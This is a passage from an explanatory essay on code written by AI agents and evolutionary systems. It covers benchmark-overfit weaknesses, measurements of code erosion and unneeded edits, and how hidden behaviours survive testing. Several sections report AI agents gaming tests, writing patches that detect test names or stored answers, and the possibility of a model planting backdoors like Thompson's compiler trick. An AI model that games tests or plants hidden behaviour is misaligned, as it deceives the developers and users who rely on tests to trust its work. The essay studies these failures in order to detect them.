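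None of the tasks came with a complete specification to check the programs against, so the team's tool, AIChilles, compares each evolved program with the human-written original. It infers which inputs are valid, generates new ones, and runs both programs on them. An input reveals a weakness if the evolved program crashes or returns an invalid result where the original succeeds, produces a worse solution than the original, or exceeds the original's running time or memory use by more than a set factor. If the original fails on an input, the input may be invalid, so the tool revises its generator.

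The comparison can't reveal a fault that both programs share. It also requires an original that people trust, which a team building new software entirely with agents doesn't have.

AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses, counting inputs that led to the same kind of failure in the same function as one weakness. Almost three-quarters concerned resource use, with 25 involving running time and 11 memory. Of the rest, seven were crashes or invalid results and six were worse solutions. Some of the extra resource use may be a trade-off, since a scheduler that searches for longer can find a better schedule. It is still a problem if the person deploying the program doesn't know about it, or if it rises steeply on larger inputs.

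One of the crashes came from a program that decides how many copies to make of each "expert", a component of a large AI model. The original program assigns one copy at a time to the most overloaded expert. To save time, the evolved version lists the 20 most overloaded experts and assigns 20 copies at once. If there are only eight experts, the list has eight entries, and the program crashes when it tries to read a ninth. Eight experts is a valid input, but the scoring tests didn't include it.

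The clearest case of growth is a program that assigns AI models to graphics processors (GPUs). The original has 45 lines and places each model on the least loaded GPU in a single pass. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the systems OpenEvolve and Engram produced versions of 66 and 456 lines, respectively. Both versions scored higher than the original on the benchmark, but on some other inputs both were slower than it and gave worse placements.

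The 456-line version tries many orderings and placement rules, then repeatedly swaps models between GPUs to look for an improvement. The growth doesn't meet the definition of bloat because the score also rose, at least on the benchmark inputs.

Length is also a poor guide to the risk. The 66-line version is only about 50% longer than the original, but each time it evaluates a GPU, it also checks all the others. For 100 models and 50 GPUs, this raises the number of steps from roughly 5,000 to 250,000. Engram produced the longest version for this task, but across all five tasks its programs had fewer weaknesses than those of the other two systems.

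Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses, using a third system, AdaEvolve, with Claude Opus 4.6. They first described the four types of weakness in the prompt and asked the model to avoid them. The resulting programs still had at least one weakness on every task.

Next, they ran AIChilles on each candidate during evolution. If it found a weakness, they gave the candidate a score of −100 and showed the model the input that exposed it. AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but most of the gains shrank or disappeared.

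| Task | Original program | Evolved for score alone | Evolved with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Placing models on GPUs | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Ordering data for reuse by a language model | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Balancing load between experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Cost of cloud transfers (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

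The gain in transaction scheduling fell from almost 50% to 3.9%, and the gain of almost 20% in model placement vanished. Much of the apparent progress on these two tasks therefore depended on programs that did worse than the original in some way that the score didn't measure. The load balancing score, however, rose when the team added penalties, so robustness doesn't always reduce performance. The failing inputs may have helped the model find a better design. The table has only one score per condition, so chance could explain some of the differences.

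The final programs' clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same tool, AIChilles, penalised the candidates and tested the final programs. The surviving programs may have no weaknesses, or they may have weaknesses of a kind that AIChilles rarely finds, and only a different search could show which is true.

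## What measurements of AI-written code show

Two studies from 2026 measured the unneeded code that ordinary coding agents write, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, the agents' code usually got worse as they extended it and was much messier than human code. In the other, the agents' changes contained about as much unneeded code as developers' changes.

### Agents extending their own code

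*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new requirement and its own earlier code, but no record of the previous conversation.

In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a given text or text pattern. In later checkpoints, it must add support for JavaScript and C++, match code by its structure, fix the matches automatically and finally support three more languages. If the agent wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version, it has to rework that code or build around it.

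The requirements specify only the program's inputs and expected outputs, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent never sees the tests or gets feedback from them, and its code carries over to the next checkpoint even when that code fails them.

None of the 15 models got through every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because the tests for earlier checkpoints still apply at later ones, so an unrepaired mistake counts again at each later checkpoint. The core tests were easier, as they cover only behaviour that the current requirements mention or show. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these, passing them at 67.3% of checkpoints.

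### How the benchmark measures decay

Orlanski and colleagues tracked two properties of the code, erosion and verbosity. Erosion is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions it makes. They give each function a mass and calculate how much of the total lies in complex functions:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

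erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and three functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120. Each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so the three total 60. Only the large function is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67.

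A programmer could reduce this to zero by splitting the large function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, and the program would still make the same 11 decisions. Erosion therefore depends on how a program arranges its decisions and doesn't show whether the program needs them.

Verbosity is the share of lines that look wasteful or repeat other code:

verbosity = (lines that break a rule or duplicate other lines) / (all lines)

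The team wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that break a rule or are duplicates, counting lines that fit both descriptions once. If 20 lines of a 100-line program break a rule, 15 are duplicates, and 5 of those duplicates also break a rule, verbosity is 30/100, or 0.30.

### What happened to the code

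Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Duplication increased by 96% and accounted for almost all of the growth in verbosity. The density of rule violations increased by only 0.3%.

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The final version accepts seven options, and a user can write each in two ways, such as `--role admin` or `--role=admin`. The first version used a standard library to handle both forms. The model later replaced the library with a separate pair of branches for each option, although one helper function could have served all seven.

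Some growth in complexity is unavoidable when a program has to do more. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, profiled 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written in a single attempt. Programs by OpenAI's o3 had an average complexity of 6.3 on easy tasks and 15.9 on hard ones, where they were also about three times as long. Each program was written in one attempt, so the increase didn't come from repeated edits. However, extra requirements don't force a programmer to put the new decisions into a few huge functions.

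Erosion also barely predicted the pass rate at the next checkpoint (a correlation of −0.018) and only weakly predicted that checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

### The comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project.

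| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Change in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Change in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The agents' code was about twice as eroded as the human projects' code and 2.3 times as verbose. It also deteriorated faster per step, but the two columns define a step differently. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while a repository's is the gap between two sampled commits, which could cover a day's work or a year's. The averages are easier to compare, although the agents' programs are new and the human projects are mostly older programs that people have chosen to keep maintaining.

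Human code often deteriorates too. Verbosity rose in 68% of the repositories, not far below the agents' figure. A high score also doesn't always indicate a problem. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Prompts, feedback and newer models

The main results come from a prompt that asked only for a working program. Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts about code quality on three models. One listed habits to avoid, such as huge functions and needless checks, and the other told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

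| Model | Erosion: basic prompt | Erosion: habits to avoid | Erosion: plan first | Fully passed: basic prompt | Fully passed: habits to avoid | Fully passed: plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

The list of bad habits reduced erosion by 34% to 57%, and with GPT-5.5 it brought the average below that of the human repositories. The code usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, except that GPT-5.4's code improved when it was given the list. The number of checkpoints that GPT-5.5 fully passed fell from 29 to 18, so the better-looking code was not more correct. Each combination of model and prompt was run only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

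*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) reported much larger reductions from giving agents feedback while they worked. After each change to the code, a tool listed the functions the agent had just edited whose complexity was above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. The comparison group received equally frequent reminders without measurements. On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, average erosion with these reminders ranged from 0.05 to 0.70 across four models. With complexity feedback, it stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint.

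Most of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for the three models they tested this way. The agents also simplified the code somewhat, reducing the total branching in these models' programs by 14% to 21%.

The team measured correctness mainly in runs that combined the complexity reports with reports on test coverage. They found no detectable change in hidden-test scores for any one model, though one analysis of all four models together suggested a small loss on SlopCodeBench. An agent can therefore remove nearly all of its measured erosion without making the program noticeably more correct.

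Newer models have not eliminated erosion either. Snorkel AI helped fund the benchmark, and its leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, includes several models released after the original study. Effort is the setting for how much reasoning a model does.

| Model and effort | Fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
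| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The best pass rate has risen by only 1.5 percentage points since GPT-5.5, and all of these models still produce more eroded code than the average human repository. Their verbosity has mostly improved. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort scores below the human average of 0.19, but the leaderboard describes a larger set of rules than the original study, so the comparison may not be exact. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from checkpoint to checkpoint.

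### Taking patches apart

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) of Microsoft directly tested whether a program could do without a piece of code, which erosion and verbosity don't measure. They examined 7,660 runs by 18 models using GitHub's Copilot CLI agent, all of which ended in a patch that passed the benchmark's tests. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

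They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid each block in turn and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

The paper illustrates this with a date-reading function that crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. An imaginary agent fixes the crash, but also adds a check on the type of input, renames a variable and leaves in a debugging message. Undoing the fix makes a test fail, while undoing any of the other three blocks of changed code does not, so only one block in four is needed to pass the tests. The renamed variable makes no difference to a user, but the type check might if someone passes the function a number instead of text.

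On SWE-bench Verified, agents' patches were larger than the developers' original fixes mainly because the agents edited more test files. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but the median ratio was 1.09 when test files were excluded. Of the extra edits, 61% were in test files and 13% were in documentation.

On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. These averages include many patches with only one code block, which is always needed because the patch does nothing without it. In patches with at least two code blocks, about a quarter of the agents' blocks were unneeded, and slightly more of the developers'.

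Goel and colleagues traced each of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the step in which the agent wrote it. The agents wrote 83% of the blocks as part of the fix itself, and only 154 blocks came from exploring or debugging. The number of unneeded blocks also varied between models of similar ability. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

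### What the unneeded code does

The team then checked whether the unneeded blocks had any effect. For each one, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote several probes, short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. The team ran these on the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's version. They managed to probe 3,559 blocks.

| Result of the probes | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
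| Block changes behaviour, and the developer's version behaves like the full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Block changes behaviour, and the developer's version behaves like the patch without it | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Block changes behaviour, with mixed results or no match to the developer's version | 302 | 8.5% |
| No difference found | 408 | 11.5% |

89% of the probed blocks changed what the program did on some input. In more than a third of cases, the developer's version did the same thing as the agent's, which suggests that the block was useful and the tests did not check what it was for. The largest group of blocks changed the program's behavior in ways that the developer's version did not, such as raising or suppressing an error on an input close to the tested ones. Some of these may be sensible precautions, since an agent can handle a case that the developer overlooked.

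Tests are also much worse at catching faults in unneeded code. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' patches. The benchmark's tests caught 83.4% of those in needed blocks but only 31.2% of those in unneeded ones. Tests can catch some bugs in unneeded blocks because damaging a block can do more harm than removing it. For example, a bug that makes an unneeded check reject every input will make the tests fail.

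### A comparison that depends on the rule

The probes also allow a stricter definition of unneeded code. Under the original rule, a block is needed only if removing it makes a test fail. Under the stricter rule, a block is also needed if it changes behaviour in a way that matches the developer's version. Under a third rule, a block is needed if it changes behaviour at all.

| A block is needed if removing it... | Unneeded share, agents | Unneeded share, developers |
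|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's version has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour in the probes | 2.2% | 3.0% |

With tests alone, agents do slightly better than developers. With the stricter check, they leave more than twice as much unneeded code, but that check favours developers because it uses their own patches as the standard. Any developer block that changes behaviour automatically matches that standard, while an agent's block has to match someone else's choices. Under the third rule, which treats both groups alike, agents are slightly ahead again. These results suggest that agents leave about as much removable code as developers, but that more of the agents' removable code does things the developer's solution doesn't.

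On DeepSWE, the unneeded share under the original rule was about 20% for agents and 21% for developers. DeepSWE tasks ask for whole features, and code made up 58% of the extra edits, compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a correlation of −0.59 between the share of tasks solved and the share of code needed. SWE-bench Verified showed no such relationship. The team did not report probes for DeepSWE, so we don't know how much of the unneeded code there affects behaviour.

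The share of code that is not needed to pass the tests depends on the tests as well as on the code. On SWE-Bench Pro, it was about half of the developers' code, several times the share on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-Bench Pro tests more likely checked a smaller part of what the patches were for, since developers are unlikely to have written several times as much surplus code there.

### Removing the surplus

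A team using an agent doesn't have a benchmark's tests, so Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up patches without them. In the first, which they could apply to 2,495 patches, they removed blocks one after another as long as the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. In the second, they showed the finished patch to the model that wrote it, or in a few cases to a closely related model, and asked it to justify each block and drop any it couldn't. The table uses the stricter rule to decide which blocks were really unneeded.

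| | Pruning by tests | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Removed blocks that were unneeded | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| Unneeded blocks found | 67.3% | 35.5% |
| Patches that still worked | 89.1% | 98.2% |

More than half of the code that test-based pruning removed was needed. Most of these wrong removals involved behaviour that neither the agent nor the project had tested. The 89.1% figure also makes pruning look safer than it was. The procedure never removed a patch's last code block, so it could not change the 1,468 patches that had only one. If all of those still worked, about one in four of the other 1,027 patches failed (roughly 270).

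The self-audit was more cautious. Of the blocks not needed to pass the tests, the models dropped 40.5% of those that made unrequested changes, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's behaviour. They could partly tell these apart because they had the problem description, which gives more information about the code's purpose than a passing test does. They still left almost two-thirds of the unneeded code in place.

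### Why the two studies differ

The two studies measured different properties of the code. In the tool with seven options, the branch for `--role=admin` adds to both erosion and verbosity, but the program needs it, because without it users could not write the option that way and any test of it would fail. A program can therefore be badly organised without containing much code that anyone could delete. Conversely, the earlier line `if x == 4096: r0 = 0` is unneeded but hardly affects either score.

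The agents' tasks also differed. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent made one change to a project that people had designed, and could follow its existing structure. In SlopCodeBench, an agent had to build repeatedly on its own design. Goel and colleagues also looked only at successful patches, while Orlanski and colleagues measured all the code that the agents produced.

Nobody has measured how unneeded code builds up over a long series of changes. If 11% of every patch is unneeded and nobody removes anything, the amount of unneeded code grows, but its share of the added code stays at 11%. The share would rise if later changes made old code obsolete and the agent left it in. Undoing blocks one at a time at each SlopCodeBench checkpoint would show whether this happens.

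### Habit or selection

The decay in SlopCodeBench can't come from selection by its tests, since the agents never saw them and the benchmark kept code that failed. An agent could still select code by writing its own tests and discarding drafts that failed them. But the main cause is probably how agents write, because changing their instructions changed erosion a great deal without changing what the benchmark kept. In the earlier equation for average program size, the effect of how agents write belongs in the term d, the average number of lines a model adds minus the number it removes.

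The habit of writing verbose code may itself be a product of selection during training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes two possible causes. When developers train a model on human preferences, the reward can favour longer answers. GRPO, a method for training models on tasks with checkable answers, also has a bias that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. The underlying research didn't examine code quality, so the link to verbose code is plausible but untested.

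GP's experience would lead us to expect more inert code than these measurements found. Agents do leave surplus code, but little of it resembles the introns that fill evolved trees. In Langdon's multiplexer run, about 500 nodes affected the output in trees that grew to as many as a million nodes. In the patches from SWE-bench Verified, 408 of about 15,190 code blocks, or less than 3%, had no effect that the probes could detect. Even if all the unneeded blocks that the team couldn't probe were inert, the share would be under 6%.

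There could be more inert code than this. A needed block can contain useless lines, and two blocks that cancel each other out would both look needed when removed separately. But a few probes can miss an effect, so some of the 408 blocks may be active. Even so, the difference from GP is very large. Most of the surplus in these patches is active code that makes a difference only on inputs the tests don't use. The weaknesses that AIChilles found in evolved programs also affected only untested inputs.

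These studies don't show how much selection adds to the agents' habits. Gurkan and colleagues left selection out and describe its interaction with the model's habits as an open question. Pelleriti and colleagues studied only runs that used selection. Chapados and colleagues varied the messages that agents received, but not the rule for accepting their changes.

The missing experiment would vary only how changes are selected. Researchers could give a model several hundred requests that add no new functions to a program, such as making the code faster or easier to read. They would do this three times with the same model and starting program, keeping every change in the first run, only changes that pass a test suite in the second, and randomly chosen changes in the third, at the same rate as the tests accept them. The model would never see the tests or their results, because that feedback could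 alter how it writes code.

Afterwards, the researchers could compare the programs' lengths, undo their blocks one at a time and probe the blocks that the tests don't need. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because programs that include failing changes would soon break, which might affect what the model writes next. But if all three programs grew by similar amounts, the model's habits would be the likely cause. If the program with test-selected changes grew more than the one with randomly accepted changes, selection would be adding to the surplus, as removal bias predicts.

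## How hidden behaviours arise and why tests leave them in place

Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the unneeded blocks of code they probed changed what the program did on some input. Such an effect is a hidden behaviour if no test exercises it and nobody responsible for the program knows about it. Some hidden behaviours are harmless or useful, such as an extra check that rejects bad input. Others give wrong answers or let unauthorised people into the system.

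A hidden behaviour can arise by accident, by selection or by design. A programmer may have left the earlier line `if x == 4096: r0 = 0` behind after debugging, the line may have helped the program pass a test that the team has since deleted, or somebody may have added it to cause harm. A test suite that doesn't try 4096 will pass with the line in place, whatever its origin. But the origin affects how rare the triggering input is likely to be and whether anything keeps the behaviour in the program.

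### Accidents at the edges

Many accidental behaviours come from a branch that nobody tested or a condition that is slightly wrong. In *Latent Mutants*, Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025) measured which small errors get past real test suites by making 131,308 artificial changes, called mutants, to 13 open-source Java projects. The projects' tests caught 67.3% of the mutants and ran another 11.2% without failing. Most of the rest were never run by the tests or stopped the program from working normally.

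The tests were worst at catching changes to the boundary of a condition, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". They missed 37.4% of these changes, compared with 5.7% of changes that reversed a condition. If a program should charge a lower price to anyone under 18, reversing the condition gives almost every customer the wrong price. Moving the boundary affects only customers who are exactly 18, so a test has to use that age to detect the change.

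If no test uses the age 18, the loop keeps whichever version of the boundary the programmer or model wrote, right or wrong.

### Code that responds to the tests

Selection can also favour a behaviour because of how the tests work. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, describes several cases. In one, researchers used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. This passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

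In another case, researchers wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They always presented food and poison alternately, and some successful networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

Coding agents can write code of this kind too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes patches that check for the names of test data, sample inputs, expected text or particular file locations. The compiler made of stored test answers is an extreme example. In a subtler case, an agent working on the date library Carbon added a branch for custom conversion settings because a visible test used them. The branch looks like ordinary code and may be correct, but it could fail on settings the test doesn't cover.

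Code that exists to satisfy a test counts as needed, because deleting it makes the test fail. But the tests don't influence what that code does with other inputs. For example, a table of stored answers has to do something when an input isn't in the table, and no test checks what it does.

Selection can shape what a program does outside the tests only if something other than the tests rewards that behaviour. This happened in an experiment by Charles Ofria, another case in the collection. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

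Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then replicated faster in the main environment.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

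The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce a difference between tested and untested behaviour without anyone intending it. But it depended on opposing pressures, since the test eliminated fast organisms while the main environment rewarded them. A coding loop that only runs tests doesn't reward anything a program does outside them. It can easily produce programs that treat the test inputs specially, but it doesn't favour any particular behaviour on other inputs.

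### Planted behaviour

A person with access to the code, or a model that writes it, can also add a hidden behaviour deliberately. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed that such a behaviour can survive even if it appears nowhere in the source code, the text that programmers read and edit.

A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. The compiler for the C language is written in C, so an existing version has to translate the source of each new one. This lets a compiler pass on information that its source no longer contains.

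Thompson's harmless example is the symbol `\v`, which stands for the vertical tab character. At first, the compiler's source must define it as character number 11. Once a working compiler contains that fact, a programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. Each compiler then passes the number on to the next one, although it no longer appears in the source.

Thompson used the same principle to plant a behaviour. He altered the compiler to treat two programs differently from all others. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that would let him log in as any user. When it compiled a clean copy of the compiler, it put both alterations back. Thompson could then remove the alterations from the source, and anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong.

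Ordinary tests would miss the behaviour as well. The compiler translates other programs correctly, and the login program accepts the right passwords. A test would have to try the secret password to reveal the problem. Such tests select neither for nor against the behaviour, which survives because each compiler copies it into the next.

The lecture proves that this is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens. The method also works on code that people have read carefully, so it isn't a weakness specific to machine-written software. But Thompson noted that even a casual reader of the source would become suspicious while the alterations were still in it. If nobody reads the source, a planted behaviour can stay there unconcealed, and its author doesn't need Thompson's more elaborate method.

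### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of all inputs. If we choose n test inputs independently and at random, the chance that at least one of them triggers it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one input in a million triggers a behaviour, 10,000 tests on random inputs will miss it about 99% of the time. The chance that at least one test triggers it is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%.

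| Share of inputs that trigger the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | In 1 million tests | In 3 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A program that fails on a fraction p of inputs has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n random tests. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

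For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%, or about one input in 3,300. A service that handles a million requests a day could stay within that limit and still fail 300 times a day.

The rule holds only if the test inputs resemble those in actual use and the tests recognise every wrong result. It also fails if the same tests helped to choose the program. Suppose we have 1,000 candidate programs, each of which fails on a different 1% of inputs. Each has a 0.7% chance of passing 500 random tests, so about seven will pass. If we keep one of these, the rule would put its failure rate below 0.6%, but the true rate is 1%. To use the rule properly, we would need to run new tests after choosing the program.

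Most test suites are not random. A good tester tries inputs where mistakes are likely, and a single test with a customer aged 18 will find the faulty boundary. Well-chosen tests are therefore far better at finding accidental faults than the formula suggests. They are much less useful against a planted trigger, which need not be related to the program's purpose.

The failure rate in ordinary use is also a poor measure of the risk from a planted behaviour. Customers may never type the secret password by chance, but whoever planted the behaviour can type it at any time. Enough random tests could show that the program almost never fails for its customers, yet provide no protection against that person.

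### Failure rates too low to measure

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this kind of arithmetic to systems such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement is at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this standard fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

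One proposed shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. But a system that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours. To keep its chance of failing in that time to about one in a billion, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. If the trend continued, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

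Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Testers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

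The same difficulty probably applies when one language model writes several versions, since the model may repeat a mistake in several of them. Agreement between the versions is then weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems.

Butler and Finelli's result applies to extremely low failure rates, and they accept that testing can establish more moderate ones. Few web services need the reliability of an aircraft. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. StrongDM reported running thousands of scenarios an hour. At 5,000 an hour, three million would take 25 days, and they would establish that failure rate only if the scenarios were a random sample of real use and the judge noticed every failure.

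However, the bound applies only to the version the team tested. A later change could introduce a new fault, so the team strictly has to restart the count unless it can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results. A team that accepts changes every day would never finish a 25-day test.

The problem has persisted since 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

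### Whether untested code decays

One might expect hidden behaviours to disappear on their own, because tests won't reject changes that damage code no test depends on. By this argument, untested code may accumulate, but any complicated function it performs won't keep working for long.

The argument is strong when changes are random. Suppose a hidden function has 20 instructions, each has a 0.1% chance of mutating per generation, and any mutation breaks the function. The function has about a 14% chance (0.999^2,000) of surviving 100 generations, and about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving 1,000. A tested function mutates just as often, but selection removes most of the damaged copies.

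Biologists have found similar decay in living things. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, studied bacteria that specialised in certain nutrients over many generations. The bacteria lost their ability to use other nutrients mainly because neutral mutations built up. *Molecular Tooth Decay* describes how a gene for tooth enamel collected disabling mutations in mammals that had lost their enamel. None of these lineages later regained enamel.

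Digital organisms can lose an ability that is no longer rewarded, but they can also keep it. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) began with an organism that could perform two logical operations, OR and EQU. They rewarded an operation by giving organisms that performed it more processing time, which let them replicate faster. When they rewarded only OR, all 100 populations lost EQU, but when they rewarded only EQU, three of 100 lost OR.

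The difference came from shared code. Every instruction that OR needed was also necessary for EQU, so a mutation that broke OR also broke the rewarded operation. EQU needed further instructions, which mutations could damage without affecting OR. Losing EQU may also have saved organisms some processing time, so random damage might not be the only reason it disappeared.

Shared code can even protect a behaviour that selection opposes. In another set of 100 populations, Ostrowski and colleagues rewarded EQU and took processing time away from organisms that performed a third operation, AND. After an average of about 2,800 generations, 53 populations still performed AND. There were many ways to disable it, but most also damaged EQU or something else the organism needed.

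The decay argument is much weaker for language models. A model can write a complete, working function in one step, so selection doesn't have to preserve a series of partly working versions. Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote most of their unneeded code as part of the fix.

Later changes are also less likely to damage the function, because a model usually edits the code that its task concerns. If it renames something that the untested function uses, it may well update that function too, which keeps the hidden behaviour working. If one accepted change in 1,000 broke the function, the function would have a 37% chance of still working after 1,000 changes. Nobody appears to have measured the real rate.

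Developers do remove a lot of untested code when they rewrite programs. Sohn and colleagues followed 10,383 of the mutants that had survived the tests and found that later changes deleted or overwrote 47.8% of them. But developers removed 86% of these mutants in the JacksonCore project and only one of 79 in a library called Time. Rewriting can therefore clear away hidden behaviours, but a team can't rely on it.

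### Silent code that later takes effect

Code that has no visible effect today may have one after somebody changes another part of the program. Of the mutants that Sohn and colleagues followed, 364 (3.5%) made a test fail within a year, after an average of 104 days and 136 revisions. In 334 of these cases, nobody had changed the mutated line in the meantime.

Sohn and colleagues attribute these failures to changes in other code that the mutated line depended on or affected. But they reran the tests as they stood at each later date, so a new test may sometimes have exposed an existing effect. Another 48.7% of the mutants were still undetected after more than a year. Some of these could never affect the output, but others may have begun to affect users without causing a test to fail.

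A failing test is a cheap way to discover such a problem. The trading firm Knight Capital discovered one on 1 August 2012, when it cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges. An old function for doing this, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where other code could still start it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software. This meant that Power Peg, if started, would no longer stop sending orders, but Knight didn't retest it.

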